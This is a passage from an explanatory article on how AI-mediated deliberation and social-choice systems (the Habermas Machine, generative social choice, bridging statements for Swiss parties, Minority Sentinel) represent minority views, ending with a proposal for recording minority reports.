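| Majority statement with a minority report | "Raise the tax", followed by the case for B, C and D and the number of supporters of each | Recorded as the view of two people | Yes |

### One statement for everyone

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the best-known system for writing consensus statements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Groups of about five UK residents used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion had six steps:

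1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote a pool of candidate group statements.
3. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings. It compares the candidates in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others, with a further procedure for cases where none does.
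5. The participants ranked the leading statements themselves, and the same rule chose the winner.
6. Each person wrote a critique of the winner. The system used the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the participants voted again.

The voting rule does not protect minorities by itself. The Schulze method always elects a candidate that more than half of the voters rank first, so a plain statement of A would win if A's 60 supporters all ranked it first. A minority's view gets into the statement only if the first model proposes compromises and the majority likes them.

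To measure how much weight minorities received, the researchers turned each opinion and each group statement into an embedding. They then placed it on a line running from "disagree" to "agree" and modeled the position of the group statement as

s = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position.

If w is 0, the statement matches the majority's position, and if w is 1, it matches the minority's. Minorities averaged 29% of their groups, and their weight in the initial statements was 0.29, equal to their share. The critiques raised it to 0.36, giving dissenters more influence than their numbers alone would have.

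This is encouraging, but a statement's position on a line doesn't show whether it includes the minority view. A statement could sit 36% of the way from "raise the tax" to "abolish it" by recommending a small increase, without mentioning abolition. Outside raters found no significant difference between the system's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority view. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. The groups were also too small to test rare views. A minority in a group of five is one or two people, and about 90% of randomly chosen groups of five would have no supporter of D.

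The participants' own opinions moved toward the majority in 29% to 32% of the discussions and toward the minority in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions. The same team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and again found strong endorsement and greater agreement.

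Critics dispute what this agreement means. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiments cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the system found a framing that nobody minded. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply to such concerns that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". A statement can do this, but selecting for endorsement does not in itself preserve a sentence that most of the group dislikes.

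The problem could grow with the size of the group. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking endorsement from a large group might produce short, bland statements, and that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English. For 1,000 residents, they suggest forming 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the statements ten at a time. D's 20 supporters would be absent from about 82 of the tables. At most of the others, a single supporter would have to get D into the table's statement, and anything left out would never reach the next level. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants inspect the statements at every level, but D's supporters would also need a way to restore what they found missing. They also note that designers could change the voting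 rule to amplify minorities.

### A set of statements with a guarantee

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to produce a set of statements that may contradict one another, instead of one statement for everyone. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts with a fixed list of options, but here a language model can write new ones.

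With n people and k statements, the process assigns n/k people to each statement. In each round, a language model looks for a statement that n/k of the remaining people would all rate highly. The process adds that statement to the set, removes the n/k people who rate it highest, and repeats until it has k statements.

The resulting guarantee is called balanced justified representation. If a group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at θ or higher, the process must assign at least one of them to a statement they rate at θ or higher. The process therefore can't completely ignore a cohesive group of that size, though the guarantee covers only one of its members.

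A view with share p therefore needs at least 1/p statements:

| View | Supporters among 100 people | Statements needed to guarantee a place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 13 |
| D | 2 | 50 |

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 support position A, 30 support B, eight support C and two support D. If the process writes four statements, each represents 25 people. A would get two statements and B one. The last would have to suit the remaining ten supporters of A, five of B, eight of C and two of D, so it would probably be a vague compromise. With 50 statements, each represents two people, so A would get 30, B 15, C four and D one. D might still not get its own statement, because if 2% of the population supports D, a random group of 100 people has a 40% chance of including fewer than two of its supporters.

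The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. Fish and colleagues also tried the whole process on 100 US residents' opinions about abortion, producing five statements. They then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is a strong result for widely held views, but with five statements the guarantee covers only groups of 20% or more.

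*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up to the original paper, limits the total length of the statements instead of their number. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people. With 200 words for 100 people, A's supporters control 120 words, B's 60, C's 16 and D's four. Four words are enough for "Abolish the tax entirely" but not for a reason. For D to get a 50-word statement, the total limit would have to be 2,500 words.

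The follow-up also proves a weaker guarantee for imperfect models. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the support that the best ones would get, and makes no other errors, a group must be 25% larger to be sure of a place. The researchers tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They generated alternative statements and measured the share that a large enough, poorly represented group would have been entitled to. That share was 5% to 19% for PROSE and 13% to 65% when GPT-4o wrote a proportional set from a single prompt. However, GPT-4o also estimated the ratings used in this comparison, so the people whose opinions were used did not judge the result.

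### Counting every faction equally

Proportional rules give D little space because it has few supporters. A coverage rule instead gives each group of like-minded people the same weight, as OvertonBench does. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) applied such a rule to "bridging statements", which try to express a party's position in a way its factions can accept.

The study used the records of 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. A language model organized each lawmaker's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023 into a network of policies, positions and affected groups. An agent representing each lawmaker used this network to write a statement about a new legislative project, consistent with the lawmaker's actual vote on it. A mediator model read the statements from one party and wrote four candidate bridging statements of at most 200 tokens. The agents rated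 the candidates and explained what was missing or distorted, and the mediator revised the one with the highest average rating. The rating and revision continued for five rounds.

Gudiño-Rosero adapted OvertonBench's coverage score so that a faction of lawmakers with similar voting records counts as covered if its average rating of a statement is at least 3.75 out of 5. The study compared bridging statements with the party's own press release on each of 12 projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The table shows the number of projects on which the bridging statements covered clearly more factions. The last column shows how closely the agents' ratings of press releases matched ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches.

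| Party | Projects with better coverage | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | – |

The bridging statements did better in 47 of 62 comparisons, but no lawmaker rated any of them. The low correlations make the results for The Centre and the Swiss People's Party especially uncertain. When Gudiño-Rosero repeated the test with speech-based ratings, the Liberals' result fell to three of seven. Press releases are also easy to beat, since parties write them partly to project unity.

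The rule for choosing a statement can conflict with the rule for scoring it. Suppose the supporters of A, B, C and D rate one candidate 4.5, 4, 2 and 1, and all rate another 3.8. The mediator would keep the first because its average is higher, at about 4.1, even though it covers only two of the four groups. Choosing the candidate with the highest coverage would avoid this.

Even full coverage can hide disagreement. The statement for The Centre on a proposed climate fund opposes the fund without showing whether any of the party's lawmakers disagreed. Gudiño-Rosero recognizes this problem and suggests that future systems state the party's recommendation and then list the points on which its representatives differ.

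### Letting a minority answer win

If a question has one right answer, recording dissent is less useful than finding out whether the dissenter is right. *Minority Sentinel* tries to do this for debates among three models from different companies. On 1,754 questions from six tests of reasoning and knowledge, 686 debates ended in a 2–1 split, and the lone model was right in 175 of them.

The system describes each split debate with 22 features, such as whether the minority introduced new evidence and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. A small statistical classifier then estimates the probability that the minority is right, and overturns the majority if the estimate is high enough.

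| Rule for split debates | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Net gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| Ask GPT-4o to judge the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| *Minority Sentinel* | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The classifier was right in 81% of its reversals, but 136 correct minority answers stayed overruled. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoff for each test using questions whose answers they knew. The best single cutoff for all six tests gave a gain of 1.08 points.

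Results were best on school mathematics, with 11 correct reversals and no wrong ones. Common-sense questions, where several answers can be plausible, had three correct reversals and two wrong ones. Three of the nine wrong reversals overall involved ambiguous questions.

A dispute about values has no answer key for the classifier to learn from. If people labeled the "right" answers to questions about the tax, the classifier would learn to predict those people's opinions. Reversing the result would also replace A with D, so the output would still contain only one of the four views. For such questions, a tool like this could at most flag debates in which the majority did not answer a serious case made by the minority.

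### Recording the minority

A minority report records opinions separately from the decision, much as courts publish dissenting opinions alongside a judgment. None of these studies tested one, but their results suggest what it should contain. It should start from the answers people or models gave before the discussion, since some dissenters will have changed sides by the end. For each position, it should give the number of supporters before and after, their main reasons and facts, and the majority's reply. D's supporters should approve the wording of their own entry. If the discussion continues, participants in the next round should receive both the report and the majority statement.

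A report that states how many participants hold each position is much shorter than a set of statements that represents each position in proportion to its support. Position D needs only one entry marked "2 of 100", whereas a proportional set would need 50 statements to include D once. But a discussion among thousands of people could produce hundreds of positions, and the report would then need a cutoff or an appendix. A cutoff could remove D, so an appendix is safer.

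Boehmer and colleagues call it highly misleading to give two opposing opinions equal space when nine people hold one and one person holds the other. Stating how many people hold each opinion also helps with this, though readers may still remember the arguments better than the numbers. The report should also separate values from factual claims and mark claims that lack evidence. For example, it should record that two people want to abolish the tax, but correct any false figure it includes about how much the tax raises.

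A council cannot decide what tax to charge from a set of conflicting statements alone, and a consensus statement may leave the question unanswered. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that value conflicts should stay visible in deliberation. The council can keep them visible and still decide, by voting for one option and publishing the arguments for the others. If the tax later raises less money than expected, council members can return to those arguments.
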